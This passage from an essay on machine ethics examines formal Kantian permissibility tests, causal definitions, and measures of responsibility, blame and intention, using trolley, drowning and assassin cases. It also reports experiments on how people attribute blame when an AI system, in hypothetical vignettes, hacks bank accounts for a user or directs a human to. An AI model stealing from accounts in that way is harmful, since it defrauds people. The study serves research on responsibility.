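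The same requirement is much harder to accept for the taxi passenger. Lindner and Bentzen say that the passenger's goals must include the driver's earnings. If the driving takes up the driver's time and brings the passenger to the station, the passenger treats the driver as a means. The driver earns the fare, but only as a consequence of the trip, and few people take a taxi so that the driver will earn money. The rule therefore forbids an ordinary taxi ride even when the passenger pays in full. Lindner and Bentzen draw a similar conclusion about self-defence, where the goals of someone who fights off a murderer must include the murderer staying out of jail. They present these cases as evidence of how demanding Kant's principle is, but most of the philosophers in the previous section would say that the passenger does nothing wrong.

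A looser sense of "goal", covering anything the agent sets out to bring about along the way, would permit the taxi ride, because the passenger sets out to pay the driver. But it would also permit the flowers, because Bob sets out to make Alice happy as his way of pleasing Celia. Neither sense of "goal" permits the taxi ride while forbidding the flowers.

### Goals and effects supplied by hand

The formal definition puts very few limits on a goal set. Lindner and Bentzen describe goals informally as some of the action's consequences, but the definition of treating someone as an end does not require that the action bring the goal about, or even that the goal come true. Bob could list "Alice wins the lottery" among the goals of giving her flowers, and the test would count him as treating her as an end. The earlier models of Lindner and colleagues required an action to have some causal influence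 on every consequence the agent intends. Restoring this requirement would exclude the lottery goal, but not a goal that the action achieves and the agent doesn't care about.

The rule does not account for the size of benefits and harms, which creates another loophole. Suppose a surgeon takes a kidney from an unwilling man to save another patient, and also has the goal of giving the man a free eye test. The surgeon uses the man, but one goal benefits him and no goal harms him, because losing the kidney is a means, not a goal. The rule permits the operation for the same reason that it permits Bob's amputation. To forbid it, a modeller would have to add a condition about consent or about how much harm the means may do.

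*Formalizing Kantian Ethics* criticizes Lindner and Bentzen for basing moral evaluation on "an informal and subjective notion of affect". The suicide table shows that this criticism is fair. The paper's alternative, a logic for Kant's universal law formula, needs no list of benefits and harms, but it does need a correct description of the action. The paper concedes that a murderer's maxim might pass if it described the murder as destroying a collection of cells, and that choosing the right description probably still takes moral judgement.

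### The trolley under both readings

In the trolley model, persons 1 to 5 are on the main track and person 6 is alone on the side track.

- Equations: survive1 := pull, and likewise for *survive2* to *survive5*; survive6 := not pull
- Goals: survive1 to survive5
- Effects: surviving affects each person positively, and not surviving affects each person negatively

Suppose the agent pulls the lever. Each of the five people benefits from a goal and suffers from none, so the agent treats them as ends. The only event that affects person 6 is his failure to survive, and the earlier table of interventions showed that this does not cause the others' rescue. Under Reading 1, the agent does not treat person 6 as a means, so the rule permits pulling the lever.

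Reading 2 forbids pulling the lever because doing so causes something that affects the man it kills, and no goal benefits him. This holds whether or not his death helps to save the others. Refraining is permissible under both readings, so an agent that follows Reading 2 must let five people die. Lindner and Bentzen admit that this reading is further from what people ordinarily mean by using someone, but they think it is closer to what some expect of a Kantian ethics, in which agents must consider everyone their actions affect.

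Reading 2 also counts good side effects, which makes it stranger than it appears in the trolley case. Suppose a woman plants roses for her own enjoyment, and her neighbour likes looking at them. Her planting causes something that affects the neighbour, whose pleasure is not one of her goals, so the rule forbids her from planting them.

Reading 1 gives more sensible answers, but they depend on where the modeller records an effect. In the trolley model, the harm to person 6 is recorded under the consequence that he does not survive, while in the suicide and false promise models, the action itself affects someone. Suppose a modeller treats the trolley case like the other two and also records that *pull* affects person 6 negatively. Pulling the lever causes the goals, so person 6 now meets every condition for being a means under Reading 1, rather than being harmed only as a side effect. The rule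 then forbids pulling the lever, even though the situation being modelled has not changed.

In *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles*, Lindner and Möllney noticed a similar problem with another principle, which judges actions only by their intrinsic value. It permits pulling the lever if the modeller gives the pull a neutral value, but forbids it if the modeller gives the pull a negative one. They think a negative value is justified for someone who believes that pulling the lever and causing the man's death are the same thing. They conclude that a moral judgement depends on how someone understands the situation as well as on the principle.

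This is partly true of all causal models. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, argue that the choice of variables is partly subjective, but that once a modeller has chosen them, the world determines which equations are correct. They suggest ways to defend or attack a choice, such as checking whether the verdict stays the same as the modeller adds more variables. A critic could use that check on a Kantian model, but it would not show whether the harm to person 6 belongs to the pull or to the death, because both versions have the same variables and equations.

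### Why refraining causes nothing

Kant's fourth example is a man who is doing well and sees no reason to help people in need. In Lindner and Bentzen's version, Alice is drowning and Bob can either rescue her or refrain.

- Equation: drown := accident and not rescue
- Goals: *not drown* for rescuing; none for refraining
- Effects: drowning affects Alice negatively, and not drowning affects her positively

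The model has two action variables, *rescue* and *refrain*. Suppose there has been an accident and Bob refrains. The table shows what happens when an intervention changes one variable at a time.

| Intervention | accident | rescue | refrain | drown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | true | false | true | true |
| refrain ← false | true | false | false | true |
| rescue ← true | true | true | true | false |
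| accident ← false | false | false | true | false |

Setting *refrain* to false leaves *rescue* false, because no equation connects the two. Alice still drowns, so refraining is not a but-for cause of her death. Refraining affects nobody and has no goals, and the rule permits it under both readings. However, the third row shows that Bob's failure to rescue Alice is a but-for cause of her death, as is the accident. The test misses this failure, which is within Bob's control, because it checks only what follows from the action variable that is true, *refrain*.

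Lindner and colleagues gave refraining its own variable without consequences so that refraining could let harm happen but never directly cause it. They point out that when an agent has more than two options, "not pulling" does not single out one of them. Lindner and Möllney explain the choice by saying that an agent counts as causing harm when it could have avoided the harm by doing less, and that someone who pulls a lever could have done less than they did, unlike someone who stands still.

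However, the test relies on impossible situations. In the second row Bob neither rescues Alice nor refrains, and in the third he does both, although the model requires exactly one action to be true. Halpern and Hitchcock say that separate variables should not stand for logically related events. In their example, a model has one variable for whether Martha says "hello" and another for whether she says it loudly. An intervention could then make her say it loudly without saying it at all, which is meaningless. They recommend that the values of a single variable be mutually exclusive, and rescuing and refraining could be two such values.

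If a single variable represents Bob's choice, changing "refrain" means changing it to "rescue", so refraining becomes a but-for cause of the drowning. Reading 1 still permits refraining, because it has no goal that the drowning serves. That agrees with Kant, who did not think that people who refuse to help are using anyone. Reading 2 now forbids refraining, because it causes something that affects Alice and no goal benefits her.

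The same repair makes Reading 2 unusable in the trolley case. Reading 2 already forbids pulling the lever, and it would now forbid refraining too, because refraining causes five deaths and has no goal that benefits anyone. A machine limited to permissible actions would have none to choose. Lindner and Bentzen's separate variable avoids this, since an agent can nearly always fall back on refraining.

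Philosophers disagree about whether omissions are causes. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) discusses a neighbour who fails to water someone's flowers, which then die in hot weather. The case has the same structure as the drowning, and Halpern and Pearl's original definition of actual cause counts both the heat and the failure to water as causes. David Lewis and Jonathan Schaffer accept that result, whereas Sarah McGrath thinks it depends on whether the neighbour was supposed to water the flowers. If that duty doesn't matter, every other neighbour who could have watered them is a cause too. McGrath's view would avoid this, but a program would need Bob's duties as input before it could work out what he caused, and the test is supposed to help find those duties.

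### The duty to help and the neglected talent

Lindner and Bentzen do not think it is acceptable to let Alice drown. They add a requirement, the meritorious principle, based on Kant's claim that people should try to further the ends of others as far as they can. Among the actions that the rule permits, the agent should choose one whose goals positively affect the most patients. Rescuing Alice has a goal that benefits one person, and refraining has no goals, so Bob must rescue her. In the trolley case under Reading 1, the principle requires the agent to pull the lever, which the rule alone only permits.

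The verdict in the drowning case depends on the goal set for refraining being empty. Suppose Bob refrains in order to keep his clothes dry, and the modeller lists dry clothes as good for him. Refraining still uses nobody, and its goal now benefits one patient, Bob himself. Rescuing also benefits one patient, and Lindner and Bentzen allow the agent to choose freely when the numbers are equal, so Bob may let Alice drown to stay dry. Ruling out dry clothes as a goal because refraining causes nothing would mean that nobody could ever refrain for a reason.

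Leaving the agent out of the count would solve this case but not all similar ones. If Bob could either save Alice or buy ice cream for two children, the principle would require him to buy the ice cream. Lindner and Bentzen also mention a requirement to protect as many people as possible from harm by circumstances, which they say gives the same result as the meritorious principle in their drowning model. It does better in these two variants, because Alice is the only person threatened by circumstances.

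*Formalizing Kantian Ethics* derives a duty to help differently. It treats omissions as possible causes from the start, because failing to help a drowning child clearly matters morally. In its example, Karli's maxim is never to help others so that she has time for leisure. Everyone wants leisure, so if everyone acted on her maxim, nobody would help anyone. But nobody can live without some help, if only as an infant. Karli therefore wills both a world in which she is not alive and something that only a living person can will. Her maxim contradicts itself and is impermissible, so she must help someone. This is closer to Kant's idea of a wide duty, which leaves people some choice about when and whom to help, so it does not require Bob to help Alice now.

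Kant's remaining example is a man who neglects his talents. In Lindner and Bentzen's version, Bob could become a great artist but wonders whether it is permissible to be lazy and enjoy life instead. Both options benefit Bob and harm no one, so the rule permits both under either reading. The meritorious principle does not favor either option, because each goal benefits only one person. Lindner and Bentzen could get Kant's verdict by adding people who would enjoy Bob's paintings, but they reject this because Kant regards developing one's talents as a duty to oneself.

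They acknowledge that they cannot handle the case of laziness. Kant argues that laziness is compatible with preserving humanity in oneself but does not further it, and they do not know what furthering it could mean beyond feeling happy. The difficulty comes from their definition of an end. In the model, treating Bob as an end means having a goal that is good for him, and a lazy life may be very good for him. Kant was thinking of Bob's capacities as a rational being, which the model does not represent.

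### The defence as a rational reconstruction

Lindner and Bentzen call their theory a rational reconstruction of Kant's central ideas and do not claim that it is the correct interpretation of him. They aim to contribute to machine ethics, which they argue requires an interpretation explicit enough to decide whether a specific action is permissible in a specific situation. They hope people will use the theory to compare different views of difficult cases and so have better moral discussions.

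For that aim, many of the test's apparent weaknesses are useful. Two people who disagree about Bob's suicide can discover that they accept the same equation and the same rule, and differ only over whether death can be good for him. In the trolley case, they can find out whether they disagree about what counts as a means or about where the harm belongs. The false promise case shows a limit, because the model doesn't represent whether Alice could have consented and so can't help people who disagree about that.

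But Lindner and Bentzen also want self-driving cars, care robots and robotic tutors to make Kantian judgements automatically, and the defence does not help them there. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) raises the concern that a human has to build this approach's causal models in advance, and that the agent cannot revise them when it gets new information or enters a new environment. Whoever writes a robot's model has already decided whether Alice's happiness belongs in the goal set, which people could argue about in a discussion.

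## Causal responsibility and degrees of blame

An agent wants to stop a runaway machine, so it pushes two people, Dora and Emil, into it. Either body alone would have jammed it. In Lindner and Bentzen's notation, the model is:

- Equations: hitDora := push; hitEmil := push; stop := hitDora or hitEmil
- Goal: stop
- Effects: *hitDora* affects Dora negatively; *hitEmil* affects Emil negatively

Under Reading 1, the agent uses neither Dora nor Emil, though almost anyone would say it uses both. If an intervention sets *hitDora* to false, Emil still stops the machine, so *hitDora* is not a but-for cause of the goal, and neither is *hitEmil*. The push does cause the goal, but in this model only the hits affect anybody, so the rule permits the push. The rule would forbid pushing Dora in alone, so an agent that followed it could make a forbidden act permissible by adding another victim.

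Lindner and Bentzen acknowledge that the but-for definition has gaps of this kind, and give the example of an agent who shoots a man already dying of poison. The shot is not a but-for cause of his death. "Shot or poisoned" is, but their definition does not allow compound causes. They keep the simple version because it is enough for their examples.

### Redundant causes and backups

Halpern's modified definition of actual cause, from 2015, allows several events to be a cause together and allows other facts to stay fixed during the test. A set of events X = x is an actual cause of φ if three conditions hold:

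1. X = x and φ both actually happen.
2. For some set W of other variables, possibly empty, φ becomes false when X changes to some other values while W stays at its actual values.
3. No smaller part of X = x meets the first two conditions.

The last condition removes padding. Without it, dropping a cigarette and sneezing would together be a cause of any fire that the cigarette started.

In the machine case, changing *hitDora* alone never makes *stop* false, whatever else stays fixed, but changing both hits does. The two hits together are therefore a cause, and each is part of a cause. Halpern observes that what people call a cause in everyday speech is often part of a cause in this sense. If Reading 1 required only that the event affecting a person be part of a cause of the goal, the agent would treat both Dora and Emil as means, and the rule would forbid the push because no goal benefits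 them. The verdict on the ordinary trolley case would stay the same, because the death of the man on the side track has no influence on the others' survival, alone or in combination.

The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a different repair in 1985, in work on tort law. On his account, a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set (NESS). *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers 2023) states this definition for causal models. A set of actual events is sufficient for an outcome if it guarantees the outcome whatever values the other variables take. An event directly causes the outcome if it belongs to a sufficient set that would not be sufficient without it. A chain of direct causes also counts as causation. *hitDora* alone guarantees *stop*, and the empty set does not, so *hitDora* is a cause. The same is true of *hitEmil*, so each person is a means individually and not just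 as half of a pair.

Both definitions also handle backups. Suppose Emil falls in only if Dora misses, so that *hitEmil := push and not hitDora*. Dora stops the machine and Emil is unhurt. The but-for test fails again, because Emil would have stopped the machine if Dora had not. Halpern's definition lets us hold *hitEmil* at its actual value, false, while we change *hitDora*. The machine then keeps running, so *hitDora* is a cause. It is also a NESS cause, for the same reason as before. The agent has used Dora and kept Emil only as a backup.

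The definitions disagree when one redundant cause produces the other. Beckers describes a case where a gang leader shoots a man and orders his gang to shoot too. Any one of the bullets would have killed him. If the leader had not acted, nobody would have fired, so on Halpern's modified definition his act is a cause by itself, and the third condition then excludes his followers' acts as causes. Rosenberg and Glymour, who devised the case, call this "a morally intolerable result". A Kantian test based on this definition would have the same problem. If Dora and Emil are handcuffed together and the agent pushes only Dora, who drags Emil in after her, the modified definition implies that the agent uses Dora but not Emil. The NESS definition implies that the agent uses both, which is surely right.

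The NESS definition can count holding back as a cause. Suppose two assassins aim at the same victim. If the faster one fired, the victim would collapse and the slower one's bullet would miss. But the faster one holds fire, and the slower one's bullet kills the victim. Holding fire helped to guarantee that this bullet would hit, so it counts as a NESS cause of the death. Beckers excludes such cases by requiring that the event have at least one alternative that would not have caused the same outcome along the same causal path or any part of it. Here the only alternative, firing, would have killed the victim along part of the same path, so holding fire is not a cause. He calls this the counterfactual NESS definition. Halpern thinks we can show at most that a definition of causation is useful, not that it is the right one.

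### Degree of responsibility

Even a good definition of cause only determines whether an event is a cause. Chockler and Halpern wanted to distinguish a voter who decides a close election from one who adds to a landslide, so they defined an event's degree of responsibility for an outcome as 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the event a but-for cause. An event that is not a cause has degree 0.

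If a candidate wins 6–5, any one of the six winning voters could have reversed the result, so k = 0 and each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters have to switch before any remaining vote is decisive, so k = 5 and each winning voter has degree 1/6. The degrees are not shares of a fixed total, since those in the 6–5 election add up to 6.

In the machine case, each hit has a degree of responsibility of 1/2 for stopping the machine, because one change (the other person missing the machine) would make it decisive. The agent's push has degree 1. Adding the second victim halves each hit's degree but does not reduce the push's.

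Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that the measure captures how people allocate responsibility, at least qualitatively, but Halpern (2018), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, calls it naive. In one of his examples, one voter controls 1,000 votes and may split them, another controls a single vote, and both support the winner. The small voter has degree of responsibility 1/2, because one change, an even split by the large voter, would make the single vote decisive. Halpern suggests several alternatives, such as weighting the voters or counting how many different changes would make a vote decisive, and cites some evidence that people do consider that number.

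Chockler and Halpern define an agent's degree of blame as its expected degree of responsibility, given its beliefs. Suppose one rifle in a firing squad of ten marksmen has live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 for the prisoner's death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has degree of blame 1/10. Neither measure accounts for what else the agent could have done or the drawbacks of the alternative.

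### Degree of blameworthiness

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner include both. They first compare how likely a bad outcome φ is under the agent's action *a* and under an alternative *a′*:

δ = max(0, P(φ if *a*) − P(φ if *a′*))

They then reduce this number if the alternative would have cost the agent more:

blameworthiness of *a* relative to *a′* = δ × (N − max(c(*a′*) − c(*a*), 0)) / N

Here c is the expected cost of an action, and N is a number larger than the cost of any available action. The agent's degree of blameworthiness for φ is the highest value over all the alternative actions.

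Suppose a woman will certainly die if the agent does nothing, but has a 0.2 probability of dying if it acts. Acting costs 2 units more than doing nothing, and N is 10. Then δ is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and the cost factor is (10 − 2)/10 = 0.8. If the agent does nothing, its degree of blameworthiness for her death is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

The modeller chooses N, and a larger N makes cost less of an excuse. With N = 4 the same inaction scores 0.4, and with N = 100 it scores 0.784. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that the size of the reduction is "somewhat subjective". They need some reduction for cases like that of Bob, who could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Bob's inaction raises the probability of Tom's death from 0 to 1, but few people would blame him. If N is only slightly larger than the cost of Bob's life, his score is close to 0.

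The score is also specific to a particular outcome. If five other people are going to die whatever the agent does, the agent is not blameworthy for their deaths, even though it had a better option. The probabilities need not be the agent's own, as with the doctor who had not read the literature.

### The two assassins

Two snipers fire at the same moment, and both bullets pierce the victim's heart. The equation is the same as for the machine, except that a different agent controls each cause. If each sniper was certain that the other would fire, his own shot made no difference to the probability of death. δ is therefore 0 for both snipers, and so is their degree of blameworthiness, even though both committed the murder.

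Braham and Van Hees, in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2012), avoid this result by considering the chance of causing the outcome instead of the chance of the outcome. On their account, an agent is responsible for an outcome if three conditions hold:

1. The agent chose the action autonomously.
2. The action was a NESS cause of the outcome.
3. The agent believed that some alternative was less likely to cause the outcome.

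They call the third condition the avoidance potential. Both snipers meet it, because each would have avoided being a cause by holding fire.

Beckers objects that avoiding being a cause is the wrong first priority. In his example, a bomb has two switches and three detonators. One detonator works if only switch 1 is on, another works if only switch 2 is on, and the third works whenever switch 1 is on. An assassin controls switch 2 and thinks there is a 0.6 chance that his colleague will turn on switch 1.

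| Switch 2 | Chance of explosion | Chance that this choice causes it |
|---|---|---|
| on | 1 | 0.4 |
| off | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If switch 1 is on, leaving switch 2 off counts as a cause of the explosion, because it helps to set off the detonator that fires when only switch 1 is on. The assassin turns on switch 2, his colleague leaves switch 1 off, and the bomb explodes. The assassin made the explosion certain, but he also minimized his chance of causing it, so he does not meet Braham and Van Hees's third condition and is not responsible.

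Beckers therefore puts the two aims in order. On his definition, an agent is responsible for an outcome if its action caused the outcome, in the counterfactual NESS sense, and the agent believed that at least one of these was true:

1. Some alternative would have made the outcome less likely.
2. Some alternative would have left the outcome equally likely but made the agent less likely to cause it.

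The assassin with the bomb is responsible because he believed the first, and the snipers because they believed the second. Beckers assumes that an AI system controls its actions whenever its program runs correctly, which leaves open whether a machine can be responsible in the full moral sense.

Beckers also defines a degree of responsibility as the increase in the chance of the outcome plus α times the increase in the chance of causing it. Suppose one sniper always fires and the other almost never does, but today both fire. The reliable sniper expected the victim to live if she held back, so she has the higher degree. In experiments by Kirfel and Lagnado, which Beckers cites, people likewise assigned more responsibility to the agent who acted typically when either act was enough for the outcome, but to the agent who acted atypically when both acts were needed. Beckers's measure gives both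 results.

### Frankfurt's case

In a case the philosopher Harry Frankfurt devised in 1969, Black wants Jones to kill Smith. If Jones does not poison Smith, Black will get him to shoot Smith instead. Jones knows nothing of this and poisons Smith for his own reasons. Jones seems plainly responsible, although Smith would have died whatever Jones chose.

- blackActs := not poison
- shoot := blackActs
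- smithDies := poison or shoot

The poisoning is an actual cause of Smith's death on Halpern's definition, because Smith survives if *poison* becomes false while *blackActs* stays false, as it actually was. It is also a cause on both NESS definitions, but it is not a but-for cause. Beckers points out that Braham and Van Hees's own model does less well because its variables stand for strategies, so Black's plan to step in if necessary also counts as a cause of the death, even though Black never acted.

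Jones's blameworthiness depends on his beliefs. If he has never heard of Black, he thinks Smith's life depends on his choice, and his degree of blameworthiness can be as high as 1. If he is certain that Black would succeed, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give him degree 0, even though he intends to kill Smith. They find this reasonable and compare him to a voter who supports a candidate whom the army would install anyway. They add that nobody could really be certain that the army would succeed.

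That reply is weaker for the murder than for the vote. If Jones is 99 per cent sure that Black would bring about the death if he didn't, his degree of blame for poisoning a man is still only 0.01. Beckers's definition makes Jones responsible even when he is certain, because he could have avoided causing the death by refraining, without making it more likely.

### Overfishing and other group harms

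Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner point out a similar weakness in their measure when many agents act. A few fishermen can safely fish as much as they like, but if more than a couple do so, the stocks collapse. All of them do, and the stocks collapse. Suppose it takes three to cause the collapse, and each fisherman thinks every other will overfish with probability 0.9, independently of the rest. One fisherman's choice makes a difference only if exactly two others overfish. Leaving costs aside, the measures give these results for each fisherman:

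| Fishermen | Degree of blameworthiness | Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility | Equal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.243 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 5 | 0.049 | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| 6 | 0.008 | 1/4 | 1/6 |

As the group grows, each member's blameworthiness falls much faster than an equal share would. Six fishing robots, each programmed to keep its own degree of blameworthiness below 0.01, would together destroy the stocks. Under Beckers's definition, every fisherman is responsible no matter how large the group is. But in his graded version, almost all of a fisherman's responsibility in a large group comes from the term multiplied by α, and he does not say how large α should be.

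Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest treating the fishermen as a single agent. Together they could have saved the stocks, so the group's blameworthiness is close to 1. To divide this blame among the members, *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages the difference each member makes over every possible order in which the members could join the group. Fishermen who are alike in every respect receive equal shares, so each of six gets about 1/6. The paper notes that the law sometimes seems to treat each sufficiently responsible agent as fully blameworthy instead of dividing the blame, and suggests that the law then takes into account factors other than blameworthiness.

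Some philosophers think that a group can be responsible when none of its members is. Braham and van Hees (2009) replied, in a draft of their paper, that people reach this conclusion too quickly. Treating the fishermen as one agent also raises the question of when a group is an agent. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, propose that a group is a collective agent to the extent that we can predict its behavior by treating it as a single agent rationally pursuing a goal.

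Researchers tried this on a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in all, who vote on how much their countries pollute. The simulation changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax might, and computed the new pollution levels. The researchers then tried to predict those levels with a simpler model in which each country was a single agent. They used the levels from before the change as a baseline.

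| How each country decides | Error of the country model | Error of the baseline | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves, which charges voters for the costs their votes impose on others | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| One citizen chosen at random decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The same citizens may therefore form something like an agent or not, depending on how they make decisions. Fishermen who never meet or vote have no procedure for making collective decisions. It may still be fair to blame them as a group, because they could have set one up, but that is a judgement about what they ought to have done, which the simulation does not cover.

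Spreading blame also raises the problem of where to stop, as with the neighbours who could all have watered the dying flowers. In *Norms and Causation in Artificial Morality*, Fearnley (2023) proposes leaving normal events out of the model, such as the singer Bono not watering someone's house plant. But in a village where everyone overfishes, overfishing is common but not acceptable, so the modeller has to choose which sense of "normal" to use before the program can assign any blame.

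### How people assign causality to AI

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked people in Britain and the United States to read about an AI system that hacks into bank accounts. Participants rated the user and the AI from 0 to 100 for causality and blame. In one study, about 160 people each read one of three versions, which differed in how much the user had told the AI to do.

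| The user's instruction | Causality: user | Causality: AI | Blame: user | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make money by hacking accounts | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| Make money | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| Neither the goal nor the method | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

The but-for test does not explain the first row. When Carro and Lagnado asked how likely the losses would have been without each party, the average answers did not differ significantly (24 for the user and 22 for the AI), yet participants rated the user as much more of a cause. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people saw the AI as having little freedom to depart from its instructions.

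They then reversed the roles, with the AI giving the instructions and a human doing the hacking. When the AI told the human to hack accounts, participants rated the human's causality at about 83 and the AI's at about 57. Participants therefore rated the human higher than the AI whether the human gave this order or carried it out. When the AI asked only for money and the human chose the method, they rated the human over 92 and the AI under 28.

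Another study split the AI in the story into a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. In the version where the user asked only for money, the user's average causality rating fell from 51 to 25, although the user had done the same thing. Adding a developer who had skipped security tests also lowered the user's ratings in that version, but hardly changed the AI's. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula does not explain the drop after the split, since the instruction raises the chance of theft by the same amount however many parts the AI has. All the studies used variants of one story, so the pattern may not hold for other kinds of harm. If it does, adjusting a measure of blame to match people's ratings would let users reduce their blame by buying a system with more components.

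### Equal blame for a means and a side effect

In the ordinary trolley case, the man on the side track certainly dies if the agent pulls the lever and certainly lives otherwise, so δ = 1 for his death. If doing nothing costs no more than pulling the lever, the agent's blame is not reduced. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conclude that the agent is "fully blameworthy for that death".

Now suppose the side track loops back to the main track, so that the trolley will reach the five people from the other side unless the man's body stops it. People typically judge pulling the lever to be less permissible in this version. But the two probabilities have not changed, so the degree of blameworthiness is still 1. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility is also 1 in both cases, and the agent is responsible in both under Beckers's definition.

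These measures relate the agent's action to the man's death, and that relation is the same on either track. The tracks differ only in how his death or injury relates to the rescue of the five, and under Reading 1, that difference shows up only if the goal is listed by hand. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner instead use a separate definition of intention to try to infer the agent's goal from its beliefs and preferences.

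## Intention: telling a means from a side effect

Asking observers what an agent intended would be little better than having a modeller list its goals by hand, because people's judgments of intention depend partly on whether they approve of the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives the example of an agent who diverts a trolley onto a workman to save a rare wildflower. Many people might say that this agent intended the workman's death, but that an agent who did the same thing to save five people did not. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) cites a study in which people rated how intentional side effects were, with averages of 7.62 for bad effects and 4.47 for good ones. Fine-tuned language models have a similar bias, so a program can't avoid the problem by asking one.

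Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition is roughly that an agent intended an outcome if some alternative action would have been at least as good for the agent had the outcome been certain to happen anyway. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would stop watering them. Suppose watering also makes the path muddy. If the path were certain to be muddy anyway, she would still water the plants, so she doesn't intend the mud.

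The legal philosopher Antony Duff proposed a similar test, under which people intend an effect if they would consider their action a failure without it. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) applies his idea to learning agents. Alice would consider her watering a failure if the plants died but not if the path stayed dry, so she intends to keep the plants alive but doesn't intend to wet the path.

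### Minimal sets and reference sets

The formal definition compares the chosen action, *a*, with the alternatives in a reference set, which the modeller chooses. An agent intends to affect the variables O by doing *a* if O is all or part of some set O′ that meets two conditions:

1. If O′ had the values that *a* gives it, some alternative in the reference set would have at least as high an expected utility as *a* actually has.
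2. No smaller part of O′ meets the first condition.

A bombing example shows why the definition needs both a set of variables and the second condition. Louis plants a bomb at the table where Sibella will have lunch with his cousin Rufus, who stands between Louis and an inheritance. Rufus's death is worth 100 to Louis and Sibella's is worth nothing, so planting the bomb is worth 100, leaving aside the risk of prison. If Rufus were going to die anyway, not planting the bomb would be worth just as much, so Louis intends Rufus's death. The same would be true if both deaths were guaranteed, but Rufus's death is enough by itself. Without the second condition, Louis would count as intending Sibella's death merely because it was in the same set as Rufus's.

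Now suppose each death is worth 50 to him. If one death were certain whether or not he acted, he would still plant the bomb to gain 50 from the other. A test that guaranteed one outcome at a time would therefore imply that he intended neither death. He intends both, because guaranteeing both removes his reason to act and guaranteeing only one does not.

The reference set matters when there are more than two options. Daniel, a philanthropist, values each school and each clinic at 1, and running any program costs him 1. Program 1 supports 5 schools and 4 clinics, so it is worth 8 after the cost. Program 2 supports 2 schools and 5 clinics. He chooses program 1. The table gives the value of his alternatives when some of program 1's results are guaranteed whatever he chooses.

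| Certain anyway | Program 2 | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 6 | 0 |
| 5 schools | 9 | 5 |
| 4 clinics | 5 | 4 |
| 5 schools and 4 clinics | 8 | 9 |

If program 2 is in the reference set, guaranteeing the schools is enough to make Daniel switch, because 9 is more than 8. He then intends to support only the schools, which seems wrong for someone who cares equally about both. If the reference set contains only doing nothing, he would give up program 1 only if both were guaranteed, so he intends both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore often use the default action as the comparison.

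But that choice can hide a bad motive. In another of their examples, an agent can save Tom and Jim and ruin his new shoes, save George and keep the shoes clean, or do nothing. Each life saved adds 10 to his utility, ruining the shoes subtracts 10.5, and any rescue subtracts 1. He saves George, which gives him 9, while saving Tom and Jim would give him 8.5. If his action is compared with doing nothing, he intends only to save George. If it is compared with saving Tom and Jim, he also intends to keep his shoes clean, because he would have saved the two men, for a utility of 19, had the shoes been safe either way. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that the reference set may include what society regards as the moral choice. This gives the right answer about the shoes, but someone has to identify the moral choice before the program can work out what the agent intended.

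The definition so far identifies which variables the agent wants to affect, but not which values it wants them to have. For example, a surgeon who operates on a man with lung cancer intends to affect whether the patient lives, but the operation may kill him. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add that an agent intends to bring about a particular value only if it thinks that value is possible and no other possible value has a higher expected utility. The surgeon therefore intends to cure the patient, not to kill him.

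### The ordinary and looped tracks

Give each death a utility of −1 and pulling the lever a utility of −0.1. On either track, pulling the lever kills one person and scores −1.1, and the only alternative, not pulling, scores −5. There are two ways to model the loop. One has separate variables for the trolley hitting the man and for his death:

- hit := pull
- dies := hit
- stops := hit

The other has a single variable for both, with *dies := pull* and *stops := dies*. In either case, the five live if the trolley stops. For each outcome of pulling, the table shows what would happen if that outcome were certain and the agent did not pull. The agent intends the outcome if the resulting utility is at least −1.1.

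| Model | Certain anyway | Result of not pulling | Utility | Intended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary track | the five live | nobody dies | 0 | yes |
| Ordinary track | the man dies | all six die | −6 | no |
| Loop, separate variables | the trolley hits the man | he dies, the five live | −1 | yes |
| Loop, separate variables | the man dies | all six die | −6 | no |
| Loop, separate variables | the trolley stops | nobody dies | 0 | yes |
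| Loop, one variable | the man dies | he dies, the five live | −1 | yes |
| Loop, one variable | the trolley stops | nobody dies | 0 | yes |

So the definition distinguishes the ordinary track from the loop, which degrees of blameworthiness did not. The agent intends nothing that happens to the man on the ordinary track, but on the loop it intends to hit him. Whether it also intends to kill him depends on the model.

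The definition also handles the case of Dora and Emil, whom the agent pushed together into a runaway machine that either body would have stopped. Suppose stopping the machine is worth 10 and each person's injury subtracts 1, so the push is worth 8. If Dora were certain to hit the machine anyway, not pushing would be worth 9, more than pushing. The agent therefore intends that Dora hit the machine, and the same reasoning applies to Emil. Unlike the but-for test, this test starts from a world without the push, where adding one body would stop the machine.

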